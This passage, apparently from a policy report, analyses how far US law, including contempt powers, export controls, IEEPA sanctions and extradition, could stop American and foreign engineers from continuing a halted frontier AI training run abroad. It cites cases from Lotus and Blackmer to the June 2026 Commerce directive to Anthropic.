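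None of these grounds lets American officers make an arrest in London. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may pass laws about events abroad but may not use its power on another state's territory without permission. A French steamer had sunk a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey could prosecute the French officer of the watch because the steamer then sailed on to Constantinople. Similarly, an engineer could break American law abroad for years and face arrest only on landing in New York.

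American courts also presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, but they make an exception for some crimes. In *United States v. Bowman* (1922), the Supreme Court applied a fraud statute to Americans who had plotted abroad to cheat a government-owned shipping company, because the law would have been much less useful if it didn't cover acts abroad. The Court left open whether the statute also covered their British co-defendant, whom the authorities had not caught.

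| Engineer | Ground for American authority | What existing US law restricts | How the United States could reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, in San Francisco | Territory | Exports of controlled technology, and help for certain foreign military or weapons work | Arrest at home |
| Tom, US citizen in London | Nationality | Much the same kinds of help | Extradition, arrest on return, or property in America |
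| Anil, green-card holder in London | His status as a permanent resident | The same as for Tom, while he keeps that status | The same as for Tom |
| Luc, French citizen in London | Effects in America, or his use of American technology | Misuse of trade secrets and of controlled American goods | Extradition, arrest on a visit, or sanctions |

### Orders that reach an engineer at home

Ruth is the easiest to stop. If the halt order forbade anyone in the United States from taking part in frontier training, she would be breaking it by working from her home there, even though the chips were in Britain. Investigators could search her home, and her pay, messages and network connections would probably show what she was doing.

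An injunction against a company, a court order to do or stop doing something, has a narrower reach, covering its employees and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. If Ruth disobeyed one that bound her, the government would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It would ask the judge to make her explain why she was not in contempt of court.
2. At a hearing, it would have to show that the order was clear, that she knew of it and that she had broken it.
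3. The judge could then fine her for each further day of disobedience, or jail her until she obeyed. This is civil contempt, and she could end it by complying.
4. Prosecutors could seek a fixed sentence for criminal contempt as well, which she could not avoid by obeying later.

Confinement for civil contempt can last years. A federal judge in New York jailed the financial adviser Martin Armstrong for about seven years from January 2000 because he would not hand over gold and antiquities that the court had ordered him to produce.

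But an injunction against Ruth's old employer might not bind her once she had resigned. In *Alemite v. Staff* (1930), a federal appeals court refused to punish a man who had worked for a business under a patent injunction, left it, and then infringed the same patent on his own. The judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that a court can't issue an order against the whole world. If Ruth joined the British company independently, the government would need an order that named her or the new company, or a statute that applied to everyone. The original injunction could still bind her if the new company were only a front for the old one, because she would still be acting with her former employer.

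### When technical help counts as an export

Without a halt order, most of Ruth's work for the British company would be lawful. The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology that leave the country. Emailing source code to London is an export, but it needs a licence only if the code is on a control list, the recipient is subject to restrictions, or the code will be used for a forbidden purpose. Published code is mostly exempt. Only the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of advanced models on the control list, and the Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May 2025.

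Ruth's typical day might involve no export of controlled technology. She reads graphs, restarts a job and changes a setting on a machine already in Britain. The Commerce Department has generally treated cloud computing as a service, not an export. It took that view in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and the industry still relies on them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

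Congress has considered controlling remote access in the opposite direction. The House passed a bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill's text, as reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as a foreign person using a network to reach controlled American items from another location. A Chinese company that rented Nvidia chips over the internet would fall under that definition. Ruth is an individual in America logging in to a machine abroad, so she would not fall under it unless the government treated her as a foreign person.

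Military work has stricter rules. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, an American who helps foreigners to design, build or use a weapon is supplying a "defence service" and needs a licence even if no object or file crosses a border. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court also upheld a ban on giving terrorist organisations training or expert advice, even about peaceful activities, but stressed that people remained free to speak independently. Ruth could probably publish an article about training methods during a halt, but a law could more easily forbid her to advise the British company on its next run.

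### Laws that follow Americans abroad

The leading case on citizens abroad is *Blackmer v. United States* (1932). Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive who had settled in Paris, ignored subpoenas from a US consul to testify in criminal trials connected with the Teapot Dome scandal. A court in Washington fined him $30,000 in each of two cases and ordered officials to seize property he owned in the United States to pay the fines. The Supreme Court upheld them, reasoning that he still owed duties to his country as a citizen. Congress had also passed a law specifically about witnesses abroad.

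*Blackmer* settles that Congress may give Tom orders while he is in London. It also shows the limits of that power, since Blackmer stayed in France until 1949 and the court collected the money without getting his testimony.

#### Export rules on what U.S. persons do

The export rules restrict some activities of U.S. persons even if no American product is involved. The rules define a U.S. person as anyone physically in the United States, an American company, or an American citizen, green-card holder or person with refugee protection, wherever that person is. Tom, Anil and Ruth are U.S. persons, but Luc has not been one since he left California.

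A U.S. person needs a licence to support certain foreign work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, or the work of certain foreign military intelligence services. Support includes doing a job that the person knows may help such work. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that, under these rules, a U.S. person might need a licence to help train an AI model for a company headquartered in China or another listed country, if the person knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

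That is probably the closest existing export rules come to banning Tom's work, and it still falls some way short. His employer is British and sells a general-purpose product. The government would have to link the model to one of the listed purposes, perhaps by arguing that a foreign intelligence service would inevitably obtain it. Tom's lawyers would reply that he did not know this would happen.

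#### Nuclear assistance

The Energy Department's rules in 10 CFR Part 810 are a better model for a halt order because they cover civilian work. Under these rules, Americans need permission before they directly or indirectly help develop or produce nuclear material abroad. The department grants this permission in advance to everyone for ordinary civil reactors in friendly countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan. Uranium enrichment and other sensitive work needs individual approval whatever the country.

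In 2017 a federal judge sentenced Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, a naturalised American nuclear engineer, to two years in prison under the law behind these rules. Ho had pleaded guilty, having recruited experts in the United States to help a Chinese state power company. The projects concerned civil nuclear power, so prosecutors did not have to show that the advice had helped anyone build a bomb.

If Congress wrote similar rules for AI and copied the general permission for friendly countries, Tom could keep working in London. To stop him, Congress would have to treat frontier training more like uranium enrichment, which needs approval even in an allied state.

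#### Emergency economic powers

The president could act faster by using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to block transactions that involve a foreign interest, which could include an employment contract with a foreign company. Sanctions already forbid U.S. persons, wherever they are, to supply certain information technology consultancy and design services to anyone in Russia. Deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

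IEEPA requires a foreign threat, so it would be awkward to use against a training run in California but easier to use against a team that had gone abroad to continue it. A president could try to forbid U.S. persons from providing services to any foreign frontier training run. Courts would probably examine such an order closely, as they did President Trump's attempt to use the Act for tariffs. Redwood Research considers the ruling against those tariffs a different matter because they were taxes, not restrictions. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that a model and its answers arguably qualify. The exemption generally protects material that already exists, so it would help someone selling a finished book more than an engineer writing code to order.

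### What happened to Americans who worked abroad

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department announced that, from October 12, U.S. persons would need a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at certain factories in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies at the time.

Employers reacted within days. The equipment maker Naura reportedly told its American engineers to stop development work immediately. Yangtze Memory, China's main producer of flash memory, asked American staff in important technical posts to leave. The Dutch company ASML told its American employees, including green-card holders, not to service customers in China until it had worked out what the rules meant. The department later exempted individuals who worked for companies based in the United States or most allied countries,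 which let many of ASML's staff resume work.

The government does not appear to have prosecuted any of these employees. It didn't need to, because their employers kept most of them away from the work. The employers did so partly because the Chinese companies depended on American equipment and ASML was law-abiding. A company that existed only to continue a banned training run would have less reason to cooperate, and its American staff would have accepted the legal risk when they joined.

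From 2016, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, all former members of the American intelligence services or armed forces, worked as managers at a company in the United Arab Emirates that hacked phones and computers for the Emirati government. They had previously worked for an American contractor that had a licence for its services there, and had been told several times that they would need a new one, but they did not get it. In September 2021 they agreed to pay a total of about $1.7 million and to give up any future American security clearance, and prosecutors suspended the charges on condition that they cooperated.

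Nobody went to prison in that case, perhaps partly because a trial would have embarrassed both governments. Congress then barred intelligence staff in sensitive posts from doing security work for a foreign government for 30 months after leaving. Former employees of a private AI laboratory face no equivalent restriction. In California, where most frontier laboratories are based, even a contract that forbids staff to join a competitor is usually void.

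Virgil Griffith, an American programmer living in Singapore, received a much heavier punishment for giving much less technical help. In April 2019 he gave a talk on cryptocurrency at a conference in North Korea, although the State Department had refused him permission to go. FBI agents arrested him at Los Angeles airport that November. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate IEEPA, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison, later reduced to 56. Part of his defence was that most of what he told the audience was already public.

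Griffith's case shows that moving abroad and sharing mostly public knowledge give little protection once a clear prohibition applies. But North Korea was under almost total sanctions, and nobody could have mistaken it for an ordinary customer. Prosecutors also accused Christopher Emms, a British citizen, of helping to organise the talk. Saudi Arabia kept him in the country for about eight months in 2022 at America's request, but then let him leave rather than extraditing him.

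### The directive that sorted staff by nationality

The June 2026 directive to Anthropic is the only case in which the American government has restricted a frontier laboratory's staff by nationality. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued it as an "is informed" letter, which lets his department require one company to get a licence without first publishing a rule. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

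That wording contains two tests, the first based on place and the second on nationality. Under the first, sending the weights to Tom in London would have needed a licence even though he is an American, because Britain is a destination. Under the second, the Harvard Law Review explains, a foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, so a Canadian at Anthropic on a work visa lost access but a colleague with a green card did not.

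The government moved quickly at each stage:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12 | Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had roughly 90 minutes to comply |
| June 23 | A customer with employees in Canada sued the government |
| June 26 | The department freed Anthropic's foreign staff, and some outside organisations, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5 |
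| June 30 | The department withdrew the controls, after 18 days |

The 90-minute figure comes from Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the June 26 letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

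Lawyers doubt that the government had the authority to impose such a broad restriction. The letter relied on a power to make interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says that regulation had never been used to restrict every foreigner worldwide. The Harvard Law Review argues that a customer who types a question and reads an answer never receives the underlying technology. The export rules' restriction on releases to foreigners inside the country does not cover a program's machine-readable form, even though a skilled person could sometimes work out the source code from it.

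This objection is much weaker for laboratory staff than for customers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the weights the clearest target for export controls, and employees, unlike customers, can access them. The Harvard Law Review agrees that access to the weights is probably a release of technology. So even if a court had narrowed the directive, it might have kept the part that affected foreign engineers. Rozenshtein adds that this part could backfire, because some of those engineers might be needed to fix the security problem that worried the government.

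The letter required Anthropic to get a licence. It did not order employees to do anything or forbid anyone to train a new model. If Luc had left before the letter arrived, it would have kept him from using Mythos 5 but not from working on a British model. It might, however, have restricted his use of AI agents. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that foreign staff could use a controlled model indirectly, for instance when an internal tool sent their requests to it automatically.

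### Whether the Sanders–Casar bill would bind Americans abroad

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would clearly cover Ruth. Reason reports that the Act's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so an engineer who ignored obvious signs that a model had a forbidden trait could be guilty without being sure the model had it.

Tom's position is less certain. In their summary, Sanders and Casar treat development in other countries as a matter for international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls, and do not mention Americans who work abroad. Unless the bill clearly covered work abroad, Tom's lawyers could invoke the presumption that American statutes apply only within the United States. Prosecutors could cite *Bowman* and argue that a ban on something that might endanger humanity makes little sense if citizens can avoid it by leaving the country.

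The summary also includes penalties for anyone who tries to "circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions. These could help prosecutors if Tom had planned the move, hired colleagues or raised money while still in California, because part of the banned conduct would have taken place in the United States. They would help less against someone who was already working in London when the order was issued. Luc has the strongest defence because he is neither American nor in the United States, and judges would expect much clearer language before applying a criminal ban to him.

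Congress can write laws that apply to Americans abroad. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, would prohibit "United States persons" from advancing AI capabilities within China. Congress has not passed it, and it would not apply to work in Britain. The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply to any of the four engineers personally, because it fines only companies.

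### Extradition

Extradition is the formal process by which one state hands a person over to another for trial. The treaty between the United States and Britain, like most others, requires dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries, though the offences need not have the same name. This treaty also requires the conduct to be punishable by at least a year in prison in both countries.

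Britain has no law against training a frontier model, so if an American court charged Tom only with that, a British judge should refuse to extradite him. He would lose this protection if Britain passed its own ban, and it does not cover other crimes he might have committed.

American prosecutors accused the British businessman Ian Norris of fixing prices in the carbon products industry. In 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, blocked his extradition for price-fixing because that alone had not been a crime in Britain at the time. But the prosecutors had also accused him of obstructing their investigation, which was a crime in both countries. Britain extradited him in 2010, and an American court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. An engineer who deleted messages or lied to investigators about a halted training run could likewise be extradited for obstruction.

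Prosecutors can also describe the main conduct in a way that fits both countries' laws. In 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at America's request. The case concerned American sanctions on Iran that Canada did not share. A Canadian judge still found dual criminality in 2020, because Meng was accused of deceiving a bank, and fraud is a crime in Canada. An AI company that hid its purpose from a cloud provider or chip supplier might expose its staff to a similar charge.

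Such cases take far longer than a training run. Meng spent almost three years on bail before prosecutors agreed to suspend the charges. New Zealand police arrested Kim Dotcom, the founder of the file-sharing site Megaupload, in January 2012, and the justice minister did not sign his extradition order until August 2024. But an arrest can remove an engineer from a project well before a court decides on extradition, especially if a judge refuses bail or limits the person's use of computers. If a minimum team has only one specialist in an essential skill, that person's provisional arrest might stop work.

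The risk of extradition also depends on the host country. Britain and Canada extradite their own citizens to the United States, while France generally does not. Luc would be safer in Paris than in London, though he would have to avoid travelling to countries that might arrest him. The United Arab Emirates has no extradition treaty with the United States, but a government can still expel a foreigner without one.

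### Returning home, property and family

A person may be unable to go home even if no country extradites them. Bobby Fischer, the former world chess champion, played a match in Yugoslavia in 1992 in breach of American sanctions, and prosecutors charged him under IEEPA. He never went back to the United States. In 2004, Japanese officers detained him at an airport because his American passport was no longer valid, and held him for about eight months. Japan released him only after Iceland made him a citizen, and he died in Iceland in 2008 without having stood trial.

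A person may not know they have been charged, because American courts can keep an indictment sealed until an arrest. Waiting is also unreliable, because since 2024 prosecutors have had ten years to bring charges under IEEPA, and the limit does not protect people who flee from justice. Tom could face legal risk at any American airport for a decade after a six-month training run.

Blackmer's fines show that US courts can take property left in the United States. Tom might have a house, a pension and shares in his old laboratory there. If he stayed in London to avoid criminal charges, a judge could also stop him from contesting the forfeiture of property that the government linked to the crime. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the use of this rule against Dotcom, though he is not American and was lawfully fighting extradition from New Zealand.

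Luc may have nothing in the United States to seize, but the president could still sanction him if the conditions for an emergency were met. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. Guillou told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts with them, and that he had trouble with ordinary payments even in Europe. An engineer on the same list could live openly in France but have difficulty receiving a salary, renting computers or booking a hotel.

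The United States cannot convict Tom's parents of his crime, but investigators could question them or demand records of joint accounts. If Tom were under sanctions, his parents would generally need permission to send him money. For many staff, being unable to visit a dying parent may be a stronger deterrent than a fine. Anil's parents live in India, so a US warrant might matter less to him unless India would also arrest him.

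### Giving up citizenship or a green card

An American can renounce citizenship before a consular officer abroad. Tom, who has only just arrived in London, would need another nationality first or risk becoming stateless. If he renounced, he would no longer be a U.S. person for the work he did afterwards, but he would remain liable for anything he had done before. The U.S. government could also refuse him a visa to visit.

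Renouncing US citizenship can be expensive for staff who have grown rich from shares. Americans who renounce with at least $2 million in assets generally have to pay tax as if they had sold everything the day before. If their shares had gained $10 million, for example, they would get an exemption of roughly $900,000 and pay 20% on the rest, or about $1.8 million. If the shares were in a private company that had just received a halt order, Tom might not be able to sell any to pay the tax.

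At least one prominent engineer seems to have given up American citizenship after the chip rules. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, was an American citizen when the rules came in, but the company's annual report in 2025 listed him as Chinese. He had lived in China for nearly two decades and ran a large company there, so he had unusually strong reasons to renounce. Renunciation also has limits as a defence, since the Justice Department described Gericke as a former US citizen when it announced the case about hacking for the Emirates.

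Anil can leave American jurisdiction more easily. He can sign a form to give up his green card, or lose it by settling abroad, although long-term permanent residents may owe the same exit tax. He would then be a foreign person, like Luc. Rules on what U.S. persons may do would no longer apply to him, but restrictions on foreigners' access to American models, like those of June 2026, could.

### What a halt order would have to add

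Existing law covers some of the things around a training run, such as American chips and stolen files, better than it covers the engineers' work. To reach Tom and Anil as securely as Ruth, Congress would have to settle several points that current statutes leave open:

- **Place.** The ban would have to state that it applies to conduct abroad, so that courts need not guess what Congress intended.
- **People.** It would have to name U.S. persons and define them. If it was also to cover people like Luc, it would need a further link, such as recent work on the halted model or the use of American technology.
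- **Work.** It would have to cover advice, supervision and remote operation as well as the export of files. The Treasury's limits on American investment in Chinese AI already contain a workable threshold, since they prohibit investment in companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.
- **Destination.** Allied countries could not have the general exemption that they enjoy under the nuclear rules.

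Congress could do all this for citizens under *Blackmer*, which has been precedent for more than 90 years. A worldwide ban on Luc would be harder to justify. Other governments might see it as an attempt to regulate their residents and could forbid companies to comply, as the European Union did in response to American sanctions on Iran. That response had little success, since large European companies left Iran anyway to protect their business in the United States. A small AI company without American customers or suppliers would have less to lose by ignoring the ban, if it could get the chips it needed.

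Matching laws in other countries would make the greatest difference for all four engineers. If Britain banned the same work, British police could stop the project, and the dual criminality requirement would no longer prevent extradition. Roll Call reported that the Sanders–Casar bill would require the new AI department to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements, but reaching one could take much longer than a small team would need to resume training.

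American officials would also need to know who had gone where. *AI Sovereignty Act* (Congress.wiki, 2025) summarises a bill introduced in September 2025 that would require the Commerce Department to report on which countries are receiving important AI work from the United States and on the later careers of foreigners who trained in the United States. The department would have 240 days to report, and a minimum team could complete a training run in less time.
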